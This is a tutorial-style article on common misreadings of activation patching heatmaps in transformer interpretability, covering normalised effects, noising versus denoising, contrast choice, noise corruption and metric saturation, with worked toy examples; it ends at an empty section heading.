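# Common misreadings of activation patching heatmaps in transformer interpretability

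## What one cell of an activation patching heatmap measures

Activation patching is an experimental technique in mechanistic interpretability, the study of how a trained neural network's internal parts produce its outputs. An experimenter runs the network on one input and saves its activations, the numbers it computes along the way, then runs it on a second input and replaces one activation with the saved one. If the output changes, the replaced activation had some causal role in the difference between the two runs. In a language model, researchers can repeat this for every layer and every word of the prompt to get a grid of results. They usually publish the grid as a heatmap, with the strongest colour where the output changed most.

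Each cell in an activation patching heatmap records how one output score changed after one substitution of activations. It is easy to read too much into a bright cell halfway through the network. The result doesn't by itself show that the model stores a fact there or does a definite share of its work there.

### The transformer as a grid of states

A transformer, the type of network behind nearly all current language models, first splits its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For example, "Colosseum" takes four tokens in Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct (Lincroft, Chan and colleagues, 2026, *PatchLens*). The network assigns each token a vector (a list of numbers, often several thousand of them) and passes the vectors through a stack of layers, each of which adds something to the vector at every position. The vector at one token position, as it changes from layer to layer, is the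 residual stream at that position, and its value at a given depth is a state.

Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, drew this computation as a grid, with the tokens down the side and the layers from left to right. Their equation for one step along a row is

$$h_i^{(l)} = h_i^{(l-1)} + a_i^{(l)} + m_i^{(l)}$$

where $h_i^{(l)}$ is the state at position $i$ after layer $l$, and $a$ and $m$ are the outputs of the two parts of the layer. State 0 is the embedding, the vector for the token before any layer has acted on it.

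The term $a$ is the sum of the outputs of several attention heads, which copy information from earlier token positions to the current one. The term $m$ is the output of the MLP, the feed-forward part of the layer, which transforms the state at each position without looking at the others. Information therefore moves between rows of the grid only through attention, and only downwards, because a mask blocks attention to later tokens. The network computes its prediction from the final state of the last token, in the bottom right corner of the grid, so anything in the prompt that affects the prediction has to reach that state. The network then converts the state into a score, or logit, for every token in the vocabulary, and the logits into probabilities.

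Real grids are large. *A Mechanistic Lens on Semantic Conflicts* (Abdelsalam, Peitek and colleagues, 2026) examines four open models with 28 or 32 layers each, so a twenty-token prompt gives up to 640 states, not counting the embeddings.

### Three runs and a fraction

Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, set out the standard procedure with a pair of prompts. The clean prompt is "The Eiffel Tower is in", and it produces the behaviour under study, the answer "Paris". The corrupted prompt is "The Colosseum is in", which does not. (There is nothing wrong with the second sentence; "corrupted" is only a label for the altered prompt, and the choice of alteration matters a good deal.) The experiment then needs three runs:

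1. In the clean run, the model processes the clean prompt and the experimenter saves its states.
2. In the corrupted run, the model processes the corrupted prompt and the experimenter records the output.
3. In the patched run, the model processes the corrupted prompt again, but at one chosen layer and position the experimenter overwrites the state with the saved clean one. Every later layer then computes as usual from the altered grid.

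To compare the runs one needs a single number for each. The usual choice today, among several that can give different pictures, is the logit difference: the model's score for the right answer minus its score for a chosen wrong answer, here "Paris" minus "Rome". Writing LD for the logit difference, the value of a cell is

$$\text{cell}(l, i) = \frac{\text{LD}_{\text{patched}} - \text{LD}_{\text{corrupted}}}{\text{LD}_{\text{clean}} - \text{LD}_{\text{corrupted}}}$$

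Each cell gives the normalised effect of one patch, which is the change the patch caused in the logit difference divided by the total effect. The total effect is the gap in logit difference between the unpatched clean and corrupted runs, and it is the same for every cell of a prompt pair. Suppose the clean run gives a logit difference of 3 and the corrupted run gives −2. A patch that raises the corrupted run's logit difference to 2 closes four of the five units between them, so its cell gets 0.8. A value of 0 means the patch left the logit difference at the corrupted level, and 1 means it restored the clean level.

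The ratio can fall outside the range from 0 to 1. It is negative when a patch pushes the model further towards the wrong answer, and above 1 when a patch overshoots. In the output-prediction experiments of Abdelsalam and colleagues, the best cell at the altered words had a median ratio of 1.01.

Each cell needs its own patched run, so a full map of a long prompt takes hundreds of passes through the model. A cell's meaning depends on how the two prompts are aligned. Overwriting the state at position 4, for example, makes sense only if position 4 plays the same role in both prompts. Abdelsalam and colleagues therefore built their prompts so that every model split the altered words into the same number of tokens. This is not always possible. *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* (2026) compares prompts of different lengths by matching fixed markers in the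 text, such as template headings, and interpolating between them. In the resulting heatmap, a row represents a pair of roughly corresponding positions, and the patch may copy a state from a slightly different place in the sentence.

### Denoising and noising

The procedure above copies clean states into a corrupted run and looks for the ones that restore the behaviour. This is denoising. Noising goes the other way. The experimenter copies a corrupted state into the clean run to see whether the behaviour breaks, and measures the change from the clean end:

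$$\frac{\text{LD}_{\text{patched}} - \text{LD}_{\text{clean}}}{\text{LD}_{\text{corrupted}} - \text{LD}_{\text{clean}}}$$

Here 1 means full breakage, and 0 means that the patch did no harm.

The denoising and noising grids need not match, which Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) call an "underrated point" in *How to use and interpret activation patching*. Denoising tests whether a state is sufficient to restore the behaviour in a run on the corrupted prompt, while noising tests whether the behaviour needs that state in an otherwise intact run. The colours do not distinguish the two, so a reader has to get the direction from the caption or the methods section, where the terms are used inconsistently. "Causal tracing" sometimes means denoising in general and sometimes one particular way of corrupting the prompt, which is why Heimersheim and Nanda advise against the term. "Resample ablation" usually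 means noising, and "interchange intervention" covers both.

### Where the plot came from

The idea behind the procedure comes from causal mediation analysis, a branch of statistics that predates transformers and estimates how much of a treatment's effect passes through an intermediate variable. In *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP*, Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues (2020) give the example of a drug that causes headaches. Patients take aspirin for the headaches, and the aspirin itself affects the disease. The drug therefore has a direct effect on the disease and an indirect effect through the aspirin, which is the mediator.

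Vig and colleagues treated the neurons and attention heads of language models as mediators in the same sense. In their example, the prompt is "The nurse said that", and the model gives "he" a probability of 3.1% and "she" 22.4%, a ratio of about 0.14. Replacing "nurse" with "man" raises the ratio to about 13.1, and this change is the total effect. To measure the indirect effect of a single neuron, they used activation patching: they kept "nurse" in the prompt, set the neuron to the value it takes when the prompt has "man", and measured how far the ratio moved. They point out that a model can be run on both inputs, whereas nobody can observe the same patient both with and without the drug.

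The layer-by-token heatmap became familiar through Meng and colleagues, who wanted to find which states matter when GPT-2 XL completes a factual statement such as "The Space Needle is in downtown" with "Seattle". Their method, causal tracing, uses the same three runs, but it corrupts the original sentence instead of using a second one. They obscured the subject ("The Space Needle") by adding random noise to its token embeddings, with a spread three times the standard deviation of the model's embeddings. They then restored one clean state at a time and measured the probability of the right answer. The total effect was the clean probability minus the corrupted one, and the indirect effect of a state was the probability with that state restored minus the corrupted one. They plotted the indirect effect, averaged over 1,000 statements, without dividing it by the total effect. The cell formula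 above does divide by the total effect, and it uses the logit difference in place of the probability. The average map had two bright regions, one at the last subject token and one at the end of the prompt, and much of the later debate about these plots concerns the first.

By 2026 the method is routine. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Locate, Steer, and Improve*, a survey of over 200 papers, call interventions of this kind the "gold standard" for locating behaviour inside a model. *A Circuit for Plural Reference* (2026) lists studies that use it to investigate factual recall, tracking entities in a text, comparing numbers and answering questions. It is also used outside language. Konda (2026), in *Transformers Learn the Mestre-Nagao Heuristic*, trained a small transformer to sort elliptic curves (a class of equations in number theory) into two types, and used exactly the cell formula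 above, with a curve of one type as the clean input and a curve of the other as the corrupted one. Lincroft and colleagues made patching available in a web browser, where people with no background in machine learning can drag a cell of one grid onto another and see "Rome" change to "Paris".

### A worked example: network A

In a real model nobody knows the right interpretation of a heatmap in advance, so it helps to have a toy network whose mechanism is fully known. Call it network A. It has five layers and takes prompts of four tokens, for instance "Eiffel Tower stands in", counting each word as one token. The positions are S1 and S2 (the two tokens of the subject), R (a relation word) and E (the last token). The states at each position run from 0, the embedding, to 5, the state after the last layer. Only three operations in the network matter:

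- Attention in layer 1 copies the first subject token from S1 to S2.
- The MLP in layer 2, working at S2, looks up the fact that belongs to the complete subject.
- Attention in layer 4 copies that fact from S2 to E.

The corrupted prompt changes both subject tokens, for example to "Brandenburg Gate stands in", and the logit difference compares "Paris" with "Berlin". The logit difference is 4 if the lookup finds the clean subject and the result reaches E, and −4 otherwise. The total effect is therefore 4 − (−4) = 8. Since the patched run can only end at 4 or −4, each cell is either 8/8 = 1 or 0/8 = 0.

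In denoising, patching state 0 at S1 puts "Eiffel" back into the corrupted run. Attention in layer 1 carries it to S2, where it is combined with "Gate". The MLP in layer 2 then receives "Eiffel Gate", which is not the clean subject, so the logit difference stays at −4 and the cell is 0. The rest of the S1 row is also 0, because from state 1 onwards the only operation that reads from S1 has already run on the corrupted embedding.

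At S2, patching state 0 restores "Tower", but attention then brings "Brandenburg" over from S1 and the lookup fails again, so this cell is also 0. The cell for state 1 is 1, because the clean state was saved after layer 1 had added "Eiffel" and therefore holds the complete subject. The MLP in layer 2 of the patched run looks up the subject, and attention in layer 4 moves the fact to E. The cells for states 2 and 3 are also 1, because the clean state 2 already contains the fact and layer 3 changes nothing. The cells for states 4 and 5 are 0, because attention in layer 4 uses state 3, which was still corrupted in these runs, so the fact about Berlin has already moved to E.

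R is the same word in both prompts and receives no information from the subject, so its clean and corrupted states are identical. Patching therefore changes nothing, and the whole row is 0. The same holds at E for states 0 to 3. After layer 4, the clean state at E contains the fact about Paris, so patching in either state 4 or state 5 fully restores the answer.

| Position | State 0 | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 | State 4 | State 5 |
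|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| S1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| S2 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| R | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| E | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

Two kinds of zero have the same colour on a heatmap. In ten of the zero cells (all of R, and E up to state 3), the patch replaced a vector with an identical copy. In the other nine, it replaced a vector with a different one, but the output did not change.

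Denoising gives zeros for S1 and S2 at state 0, even though network A needs both subject tokens, because it restores them one at a time and neither is enough without the other. Noising gives the opposite result. Writing "Brandenburg" into S1 at state 0 of the clean run makes the subject "Brandenburg Tower", so the lookup fails, the logit difference drops from 4 to −4, and the noising cell is 1. Heimersheim and Nanda describe a similar toy circuit for completing "Nobel Peace" with "Prize", in which a head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace" and a neuron in the next layer responds to the combination. With random words as the corrupted prompt, denoising identifies only the neuron, while noising also identifies the head and both embeddings.

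Real heatmaps have intermediate values and more clutter, but the outline is often recognisable. *Contrastive Projection* (2026) reports a noising experiment on Phi-2, a small language model, that patched states from a prompt about a cold dog into a matching prompt about a hot dog. Unpatched, the model continued the hot-dog prompt with "too spicy for the child". Patching "dog" in layer 2 changed the continuation to "panting heavily", which describes an animal rather than food, but the same patch in layer 20 had no effect. Patching the later word "was" had no effect in layer 2 but changed the meaning in layer 20. Patching "hot" made no real difference even in layer 2, because attention in the first layer had already copied it to "dog". In network A's terms, "hot" is S1 from state 1 onwards, "dog" is S2 and "was" is E.

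Abdelsalam and colleagues found a similar sequence when they gave four models short Python programs, some with a misleading comment or function name. In one example, where the altered word was "odd", the high values appeared first at that word, then at a "0" later in the code, and then at the last token. Across all their runs, the best layer was typically around layer 2 for the altered words, 10 or 11 for the tokens in between, and 23 to 26 for the last token. The tokens in between had a median best value of 0.52, whereas network A would have a value of 1.

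### Grids of residual states, attention outputs and MLP outputs

So far each patch has replaced a whole state, which is the sum of everything the layers up to that point have added at one position. An experimenter can also replace a single term of that sum. Patching an MLP output replaces only $m_i^{(l)}$ and leaves the rest of the residual stream at its corrupted value, and patching an attention output does the same with $a_i^{(l)}$. All three kinds of patch give similar-looking grids of layers by positions. TransformerLens, a Python library for interpretability research, produces all three with one function call, according to its documentation page *transformer lens.patching*. It can also patch individual attention heads, in which case the grid often has heads along one side instead of positions.

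In network A the three grids differ. The residual state grid has five cells with a 1. The MLP grid has only one, at S2 in layer 2, since putting the clean fact there is enough for attention in layer 4 to pass it on. The attention grid also has a single 1, at E in layer 4. Its cell for S2 in layer 1 is 0, even though the network needs that step to answer, because the patch delivers "Eiffel" to a position that still holds "Gate". So a run of three bright cells in a residual grid need not mean that three layers contributed. At S2, layer 3 does nothing, and state 3 is bright because the network has not yet used or lost what layer 2 put there.

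A column headed "layer 4" in a residual grid may hold the state that enters layer 4 or the one that leaves it, because each layer has several places to patch. *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* lists five: the residual stream before attention, the attention output, the residual stream between attention and MLP, the MLP output, and the residual stream after the MLP. In network A, the states entering and leaving layer 4 are states 3 and 4, and between them S2 goes from 1 to 0 while E goes from 0 to 1. The ready-made residual grid in TransformerLens uses the state at the start of each layer, so for network A it would omit state 5. The function also returns whatever metric the user supplies, so it divides by the total effect only if the user has built that into the metric.

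### The statement that one cell licenses

It is easy to conclude more from a patching result than it measures. Cirillo, Amerini and Cavallaro (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability of Deep Neural Networks*, demonstrate patching on a transformer that classifies sounds. They ran it on a recording of rain and replaced the first layer's MLP output with the one from a recording of a vacuum cleaner. The score for "vacuum cleaner" rose from 0.002 to 7.753 and the classification flipped. The same happened with the MLPs of the next two layers, and they conclude that these early layers are "causally responsible for the vacuum cleaner prediction". Their experiment shows that any one of the three MLP outputs, patched into the rain run, is enough to produce that prediction. The reverse patch, from the rain run into the vacuum cleaner run, would test whether the model depends on those outputs when it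 classifies the vacuum cleaner recording.

A literal reading of a cell consists of the two prompts, the direction of the patch, the kind of activation, its place in the grid, the metric and the change in the output, without any further claim. Most published heatmaps show averages, over 200 pairs of curves in Konda's case, and the reading then applies to the mean over those pairs. For the cell at S2, state 2, of network A, the literal reading is that in a run on "Brandenburg Gate stands in", replacing the state at the second token after layer 2 with the state from "Eiffel Tower stands in" moves the logit difference between "Paris" and "Berlin" from −4 to 4. All later layers compute as usual, and the change equals the full gap between the two unpatched runs.

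## Which difference between the two prompts the heatmap shows

Each cell in the heatmap measures an effect for a particular pair of prompts, so a different pair can give a different map of the same model. A patch changes only what differs between the two runs. Suppose both prompts are in English and a component detects this. The saved activation carries the same information as the one it replaces, so the output doesn't change. If the two activations are exactly equal, the cell is exactly 0 in both denoising and noising, however much the model depends on the component.

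Network A's corrupted prompt, "Brandenburg Gate stands in", changes both subject tokens of "Eiffel Tower stands in". Changing only the first would give "Brandenburg Tower stands in", and changing only the second would give "Eiffel Gate stands in". The lookup in layer 2 fails on all three corrupted prompts, so the total effect is 8 for each. The table gives the denoising values of four patches, with an asterisk where the clean and corrupted activations are identical.

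| Patch | Both words changed | Only first word changed | Only second word changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| State 0 at S1 | 0 | 1 | 0* |
| State 0 at S2 | 0 | 0* | 1 |
| Attention output of layer 1 at S2 | 0 | 1 | 0* |
| State 1 at S2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The network can't answer without the copying step that attention performs in layer 1, but a reader who saw only the last column might conclude that this attention does nothing for the answer. Noising would not correct the mistake, since that patch also replaces "Eiffel" with "Eiffel". The 0 in the first column is different because the patch there does change the activation. Heimersheim and Nanda suggest the same procedure for their "Nobel Peace" circuit, replacing only "Nobel" and then only "Peace" to narrow down which component depends on which word.

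### One landmark, three contrasts

Heimersheim and Nanda's main example is the prompt "The Colosseum is in", which a model should complete with "Rome". Patching from "The Louvre is in" locates the components that process the landmark and recall where it is. Patching from the Italian "Il Colosseo è dentro" locates where the model represents the prompt's language. This patch may not show the components that recall the fact, because the model may use the same ones for both languages. A third pair keeps the Colosseum in both prompts but ends one with "in the city of" and the other with "in the country of". Patching between these two locates what determines which attribute of the landmark the model recalls.

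Each contrast needs a metric that differs between its two prompts. "Rome" minus "Paris" works for the Louvre pair, but "Rome" minus "Italy" is the natural choice for the last pair. If the metric has the same value on both unpatched prompts, the total effect is 0 and the normalised effect is undefined.

Patching always misses processing that the two prompts share. With "Angela Merkel is the leader of" and "Joe Biden is the leader of", it finds components that distinguish Merkel from Biden. It misses any that recognise a political leader or determine that the answer is a country, though the model may well need both to get to "Germany".

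*Separating Tongue from Thought* (2024) reports a real experiment like the language example. Its translation prompts vary in input language, output language and the concept to translate. The score for a concept in a given language is the total probability of all tokens that could begin a word for that concept in that language. An experimenter can therefore tell whether a patch changed the concept, the language or both.

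### The indirect object task

Much of the evidence on how the contrast affects the map comes from indirect object identification, a task in which a model completes sentences such as "John and Mary went to the store. John gave a bottle of milk to". The right answer is "Mary", the indirect object. The logit difference usually compares it with the wrong answer "John", the subject, whose name occurs twice.

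In 2023 Wang and colleagues published a circuit for this task in GPT-2 small, a model with 144 attention heads. Duplicate token heads and induction heads detect that "John" has occurred before and where. S-inhibition heads use this information to reduce the name mover heads' attention to "John", and the name movers copy the name they attend to into the prediction. Two negative name movers have the opposite effect, making the name they attend to less likely.

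The clean prompt has the names "John and Mary … John". Heimersheim and Nanda list several ways to corrupt it, each of which traces a different property.

| Names in the corrupted prompt | Right answer there | What the contrast traces |
|---|---|---|
| John and Alice … John | Alice | Where the model represents the names themselves |
| John and Mary … Mary | John | The indirect object's name and its position |
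| Mary and John … Mary | John | The indirect object's name only, since it still comes second |
| John and Mary … Alice | None | Features of the task itself, such as whether a name occurs twice |
| Alice and Bob … Charlie | None | All of these, to find and confirm every relevant component |

The second and third corruptions use the same two names and have the same right answer. But the second changes the activations of a head that carries only the position of the indirect object, while the third leaves them unchanged, so the head scores 0 under the third.

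Zhang and Nanda measured how much the choice matters by averaging denoising effects over 500 prompts and counting a head as detected if its effect was at least two standard deviations from the mean. First they replaced the second "John" with "Mary", as in the second row of the table. Using the logit difference, they detected three of the four S-inhibition heads but only one of the three name movers. Then they left the second "John" alone and gave the first two people random names, as in "Alice and Bob … John". This time they detected all three name movers and the two negative name movers, but no other heads. Judging by the circuit, the S-inhibition heads may have gone undetected because restoring one still steers the name movers to the second name, which is Bob in the corrupted prompt, so the score for "Mary" doesn't rise.

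A head's rank can change a lot with the choice of corrupted prompt. Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, ranked all 144 heads by their noising effects. When the corrupted prompt had three unrelated names, an induction head in the sixth layer (L5H5, since the labels count from zero) came second. When they swapped the names instead, so that both prompts contained a repeated name, it fell out of the top 26, which is the number of heads in the published circuit. So did the other three induction heads. With three unrelated names, there is no repetition for these heads to detect, and Vaidyanathan and colleagues attribute the heads' place in the top 26 to interaction, the part of a patching effect that depends on activations in the rest of the model. Induction heads can still be detected with the swap, as Zhang and Nanda found one that way using denoising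 and a different cut-off.

### Random noise as the corrupted prompt

Meng and colleagues corrupted the subject with random noise, so they compared a recognisable subject with an unrecognisable one. The alternative, token replacement, substitutes a similar subject.

Zhang and Nanda compared noise with token replacement on factual recall in GPT-2 XL. They built 145 pairs of equal-length prompts with different answers, and patched MLP outputs at the last subject token, five neighbouring layers at a time. Under noise, the effects peaked clearly around layer 16. Under token replacement, this peak did not stand out at all, whether they measured probability or logit difference. Across the window sizes they tried, the largest effect under noise was 2 to 5 times the largest under replacement.

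They suspect that noise puts the model off distribution, meaning that its layers receive inputs unlike anything from training and stop working in their normal way. Their evidence comes from the indirect object task:

- On clean prompts, the name movers gave 0.58 of their attention to the indirect object on average. Swapping the names preserved this pattern, with the roles of the two names exchanged. Noise on the second "John" split the attention, with 0.26 for the indirect object and 0.21 for the subject.
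- Restoring the values of the S-inhibition heads brought the logit difference all the way back after a swap (1.04), but only about halfway after noise (0.49).
- One duplicate token head, which helps on clean prompts, came out as harmful under noise.

The two methods also identified mostly different heads on a task where GPT-2 small has to complete "The war lasted from the year 1745 to the year 17" with a later year. The heads found by token replacement overlapped well with those other researchers had found by more elaborate methods, while the noise results were, in Zhang and Nanda's words, "extremely noisy".

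The evidence does not establish that the layer 16 peak is an artefact. Zhang and Nanda call it tentative and say they do not claim that results from noise are illusory or overly inflated. In GPT-J, a larger model, the difference was reversed on addition and subtraction, where token replacement gave a concentration up to 4 times sharper than noise did. On multiplication, the two methods gave nearly the same concentration.

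Part of the gap may also arise because noise and replacement remove different information. Replacing the Eiffel Tower with the Colosseum changes which landmark the sentence is about, but both are famous buildings in European capitals. Noise can remove both the landmark's identity and these shared properties. Components that detect only that the subject is a landmark can then contribute to the peak, whereas under replacement they cancel out. If so, both maps are accurate about their own contrast, and the mistake is to read the noise map as if it isolated the recall of one particular fact.

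Noise also has a practical drawback, because researchers must choose how strong to make it. Heimersheim and Nanda warn that with slightly less noise than Meng and colleagues used, the model can still recover the right answer. Zhang and Nanda recommend replacing tokens wherever possible and using noise only when no suitable replacement exists or the token counts can't be matched. *Ablate and Rescue* (2026) follows this advice by replacing a single noun, verb or adjective in each prompt.

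*Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) still uses noise, at the original strength of three standard deviations. Two other tests support its localisation. A gradient-based method identified the same tokens and layers, and disabling MLPs confirmed the concentration in early to middle layers.

A more direct check is to repeat the experiment with another corruption. *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) reports that under noise, the model produced degenerate text in 6 of 10 test cases, with repeated characters, code fragments or HTML tags where the researchers had expected ordinary English. They worried that such a baseline makes the total effect too large and inflates every recovery percentage.

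If the clean logit difference is 3, the patched one is 1 and the corrupted one is 0, the patch has restored a third of the total effect. If noise pushes the corrupted run down to −3 and the patched run still reaches 1, the same formula gives two thirds. The researchers therefore reran their core measurements with neutral words in place of noise, and all their structural claims held.

### Changing the contrast within one study

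Studies from 2026 increasingly run several contrasts side by side. In *When Models Decide and When They Bind*, Wong, Nouwen and Gatt (2026) examined how models answer multiple-choice questions, which requires choosing an option and then producing its letter. They write that the corrupted prompt "essentially defines the task", and they used one kind that gives the correct text a different letter and another that keeps the letters in place but moves the correct text.

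They then patched the state at the line break after an option. The corrupted prompt pairs the letters with different texts, so the clean state can be patched in after either the option with the same text or the option with the same letter. The values below are normalised effects on the logit of the clean answer.

| Model | What moved | Patched into same text | Patched into same letter |
|---|---|---|---|
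| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | Letter | 1.02 | 0.94 |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | Text | 0.70 | 0.18 |
| Qwen3-8B | Letter | 0.76 | 0.72 |
| Qwen3-8B | Text | 0.71 | 0.91 |

The moved-text prompts show that the destination matters in both models, but in opposite ways. The moved-letter prompts alone would suggest that it hardly matters in either. Wong and colleagues also patched a single direction within the state, which a linear classifier had learned to use to tell correct options from wrong ones. In both models and under both contrasts, this worked much better when the destination had the same letter. For Llama with moved letters, for example, the value was 0.87 for the same letter and −0.01 for the same text.

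Agreement across contrasts is also useful when the result is negative. In *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression*, Datta, Marreddy and colleagues (2026) studied prompts such as "The number of a's in apple is". They changed the word ("ada" for "apple"), the letter ("p" for "a") or both, and published a separate, labelled heatmap for each. In Qwen2.5-3B they found no attention head that strongly and consistently restored the right count, only scattered effects below 5%. The word contrast alone could have missed a head that carries the identity of the letter, because the letter is the same in both prompts, but all three contrasts together were less likely to miss it.

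The heatmap also depends on what the two prompts share, although it never shows the shared part. Opiełka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson (2026), in *Causality ≠ Invariance*, kept the same kind of contrast but changed the prompt format. Their clean prompts give examples of a relation, such as "Hot → Cold, Big → Small" for antonyms, followed by a word to complete. The corrupted prompts break the relation ("House → Cold, Eagle → Small"). They tested seven relations in three formats: open questions in English, open questions in another language, and multiple choice.

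In Llama 3.1 70B, three attention heads were among the ten most important in every format, while six were in the top ten only for multiple choice. Opiełka and colleagues also summed the outputs of the highest-ranked heads to get a "function vector" for each relation. For the same relation, the vectors from open questions and from multiple choice were nearly orthogonal.

Patching activations from English open questions into French ones raised the probability of the right answer by 0.22 for the best head, but patching them into multiple-choice prompts raised it by only 0.02. Patching from multiple-choice prompts into English open questions raised it by 0.23 for the best head. A few of the same heads appeared repeatedly across these experiments, which suggests that they matter in several formats, but a heatmap from one format doesn't show that they carry the same information in another.

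*Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (2026) reports that even rephrasing the same input can produce substantially different circuits.

Different maps need not mean different mechanisms. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) extracted 75 circuits from five models with an automated method that removes connections one after another by patching. The task was always to copy a token from earlier in the sequence, and only the tokens' frequency in the training data varied. Although the circuits looked specialised for rare or common tokens, connections found for one frequency band generally helped on the others too. In every model except the smallest, a core of connections shared by most bands recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance.

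Makou and colleagues checked that their tests could detect a real difference by training small transformers to follow two separate rules, and the tests found two mechanisms in those models. Their circuits don't distinguish token positions, so the result doesn't transfer directly to a grid of layers and positions. Testing the components from each map on the other map's prompts is still an obvious precaution before inferring two mechanisms from two maps.

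### Narrow and broad contrasts

A narrow contrast would ideally change only one property, but natural language rarely allows this. *Compared to What?* (2026) discusses the problem for experiments that only compare a model's outputs. For instance, a researcher can change a patient's gender in a prompt by swapping the pronouns or by stating the gender outright, and the model may react to the wording as well as to the gender. Activation patching starts from the same kind of edit, so it has the same problem. Replacing the Eiffel Tower with the Colosseum changes the city, but also the country and the age of the building.

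Heimersheim and Nanda recommend narrow contrasts for exploration because such contrasts help identify what each component tracks. A narrow contrast also makes denoising more sensitive, since there is less to restore. In Network A, for example, the attention output of layer 1 scored 0 when both subject words changed and 1 when only the first did. Noising tends to be too sensitive, and a narrow contrast helps by reducing the number of components that matter.

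The choice between noising and denoising also matters less when the prompts are similar. Vaidyanathan and colleagues ranked GPT-2 small's heads by each method. On the indirect object task, the rank correlation between the two methods was 0.919 with swapped names and 0.509 with three unrelated names. On a grammar task where a single word changed between singular and plural, it was 0.996.

However, the induction heads dropped out of the top 26 with the same swapped names that gave such consistent rankings. Consistency between the two directions therefore doesn't show that a map is complete, because both can miss a component that computes the same thing on both prompts. A broad contrast lets more components appear but gives less information about each one. If all three names change, a bright cell could reflect the names themselves, their positions or the repetition.

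Several narrow contrasts are more informative than one broad one for a first look, but a broad contrast is better for testing a finished hypothesis. Heimersheim and Nanda's version of this test varies every property that the proposed circuit handles, replaces all activations outside the circuit with corrupted ones, and checks whether the model behaves as before.

### Putting the contrast into the claim and the caption

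*Vision-Default, Prior-Override* (2026) is a good example of how to word a claim about what the two prompts isolate. The experiment gives a vision-language model a picture of an object in an unusual colour, with one prompt that calls for the colour in the picture and another that calls for the object's usual colour. Because only the prompt varies, the paper describes the contrast as targeting "components that mediate which information source the model surfaces". That is a narrower claim than having found where the model processes colour. A component that detects the colour in the picture could behave the same way under both prompts and therefore not appear in the heatmap.

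A claim about factual recall should also state the comparison between the prompts. "The middle layers retrieve the location of the Eiffel Tower" omits it, so a better claim is "Patching these layers restores the preference for Paris over Rome when the Colosseum has replaced the Eiffel Tower." For a dark cell, "no effect on this contrast" is safer than "not involved". If the corrupted run used noise, the claim should say so and give the noise strength, because "without the subject" could also mean that the subject was replaced with a different landmark or a blank.

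A caption can do most of this in a few lines, for example:

Each cell of the heatmap shows the normalised effect of copying one residual stream state from a run on "The Eiffel Tower is in" into a run on "The Colosseum is in", measured by the logit of "Paris" minus the logit of "Rome". The prompts name different landmarks, but both are English statements about where a landmark is, so the heatmap does not test for components that handle only those shared properties.

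## How the metric, the patching window and the colour scale shape the picture

Two heatmaps from the same model, prompts and patches can look quite different. One reason is the metric. A patch changes the logits of every token in the vocabulary, and the experimenter has to reduce them to one number per cell.

### One set of patches under four metrics

In the simplest case a model has only two possible answers, one right and one wrong. The probability of the right answer then depends only on the logit difference (LD):

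$$P(\text{right}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\text{LD}}}$$

Suppose a model chooses between two tokens, and a patch raises the logit difference by 2. If the corrupted run starts at −1, the probability of the correct token goes from 27% to 73%. If it starts at −6, the same increase takes the probability only from 0.2% to 1.8%. Real models choose between many thousands of tokens, but the curve has a similar shape. Heimersheim and Nanda note that adding 2 to a logit can raise the probability by 1 or by 40 percentage points, depending on the baseline.

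Suppose the logit difference is −5 in the corrupted run and 5 in the clean run. An experimenter patches the residual stream at six successive layers, and each layer's state brings the logit difference 2 closer to its clean value. The three middle columns show normalised effects.

| Layer | Logit difference after the patch | Effect in logit difference | Effect in log probability | Effect in probability | Right answer ranked first? |
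|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | No |
| 2 | −3 | 0.20 | 0.39 | 0.04 | No |
| 3 | −1 | 0.40 | 0.74 | 0.27 | No |
| 4 | 1 | 0.60 | 0.94 | 0.73 | Yes |
| 5 | 3 | 0.80 | 0.99 | 0.96 | Yes |
| 6 | 5 | 1 | 1 | 1 | Yes |

When the metric is probability, nearly half of the total effect appears between layers 3 and 4, and when it is rank, all of it does. Every layer contributes the same amount, but a reader of either plot might conclude that something decisive happens at layer 4. Log probability makes the early layers look more important because it saturates. It can't rise above 0, so it hardly changes once the right answer is the most likely one.

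Heimersheim and Nanda show the same thing in GPT-2 medium with the prompt "The Eiffel tower is located in the city of". The rank of the right answer jumped around layer 15 and barely changed at other layers. Around layer 17, the logit difference rose modestly but the probability jumped. The log probability was flat after that layer.

Saturation can also make the location of a peak nearly arbitrary. In *Test, then Route*, Thavarasa and Sukumar (2026) gave models a rule such as "dog" for numbers greater than 5 and "cat" otherwise. They copied in the last token's state from a prompt with a number on the other side of the threshold, and counted how often the answer flipped. They planned to study the layer with the highest flip rate. But in Qwen3-8B the rate was at least 0.95 from layer 23 on, so which layer ranked first depended on single prompts. For Tamil prompts, layer 25 had the highest rate,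 but a follow-up test there scored 0.57, just below its cut-off of 0.6. At layer 23, the prompts in all six languages passed that test.

The metric can change which tokens look important. Zhang and Nanda patched MLP outputs in GPT-2 XL on factual prompts, added up the effects over all layers at the last subject token, and divided by the same sum for the middle subject tokens. With token replacement, the ratio was 4.33 in probability and 1.22 in logit difference. With noise, it was 1.74 in probability and 0.77 in logit difference, so the last subject token had a larger effect than the middle tokens in probability but a smaller one in logit difference.

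Heimersheim and Nanda trust the logit difference most when metrics disagree, because the logits are close to a linear function of the model's final state. A head that always adds 1 to the logit difference therefore scores about 1 whatever the rest of the model is doing, whereas its effect on probability depends on the baseline. The logit difference also leaves out the effect of a component that raises the logits of all names equally, which would be counted if the metric were the probability of "Mary" alone.

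Accuracy is still a reasonable choice for testing a finished circuit, because the test is whether the model still gets the answer right. Computing several metrics adds little computation compared with running the model, and a pattern that appears under all of them is better evidence than one that appears under only one.

### Effects below 0 and above 1

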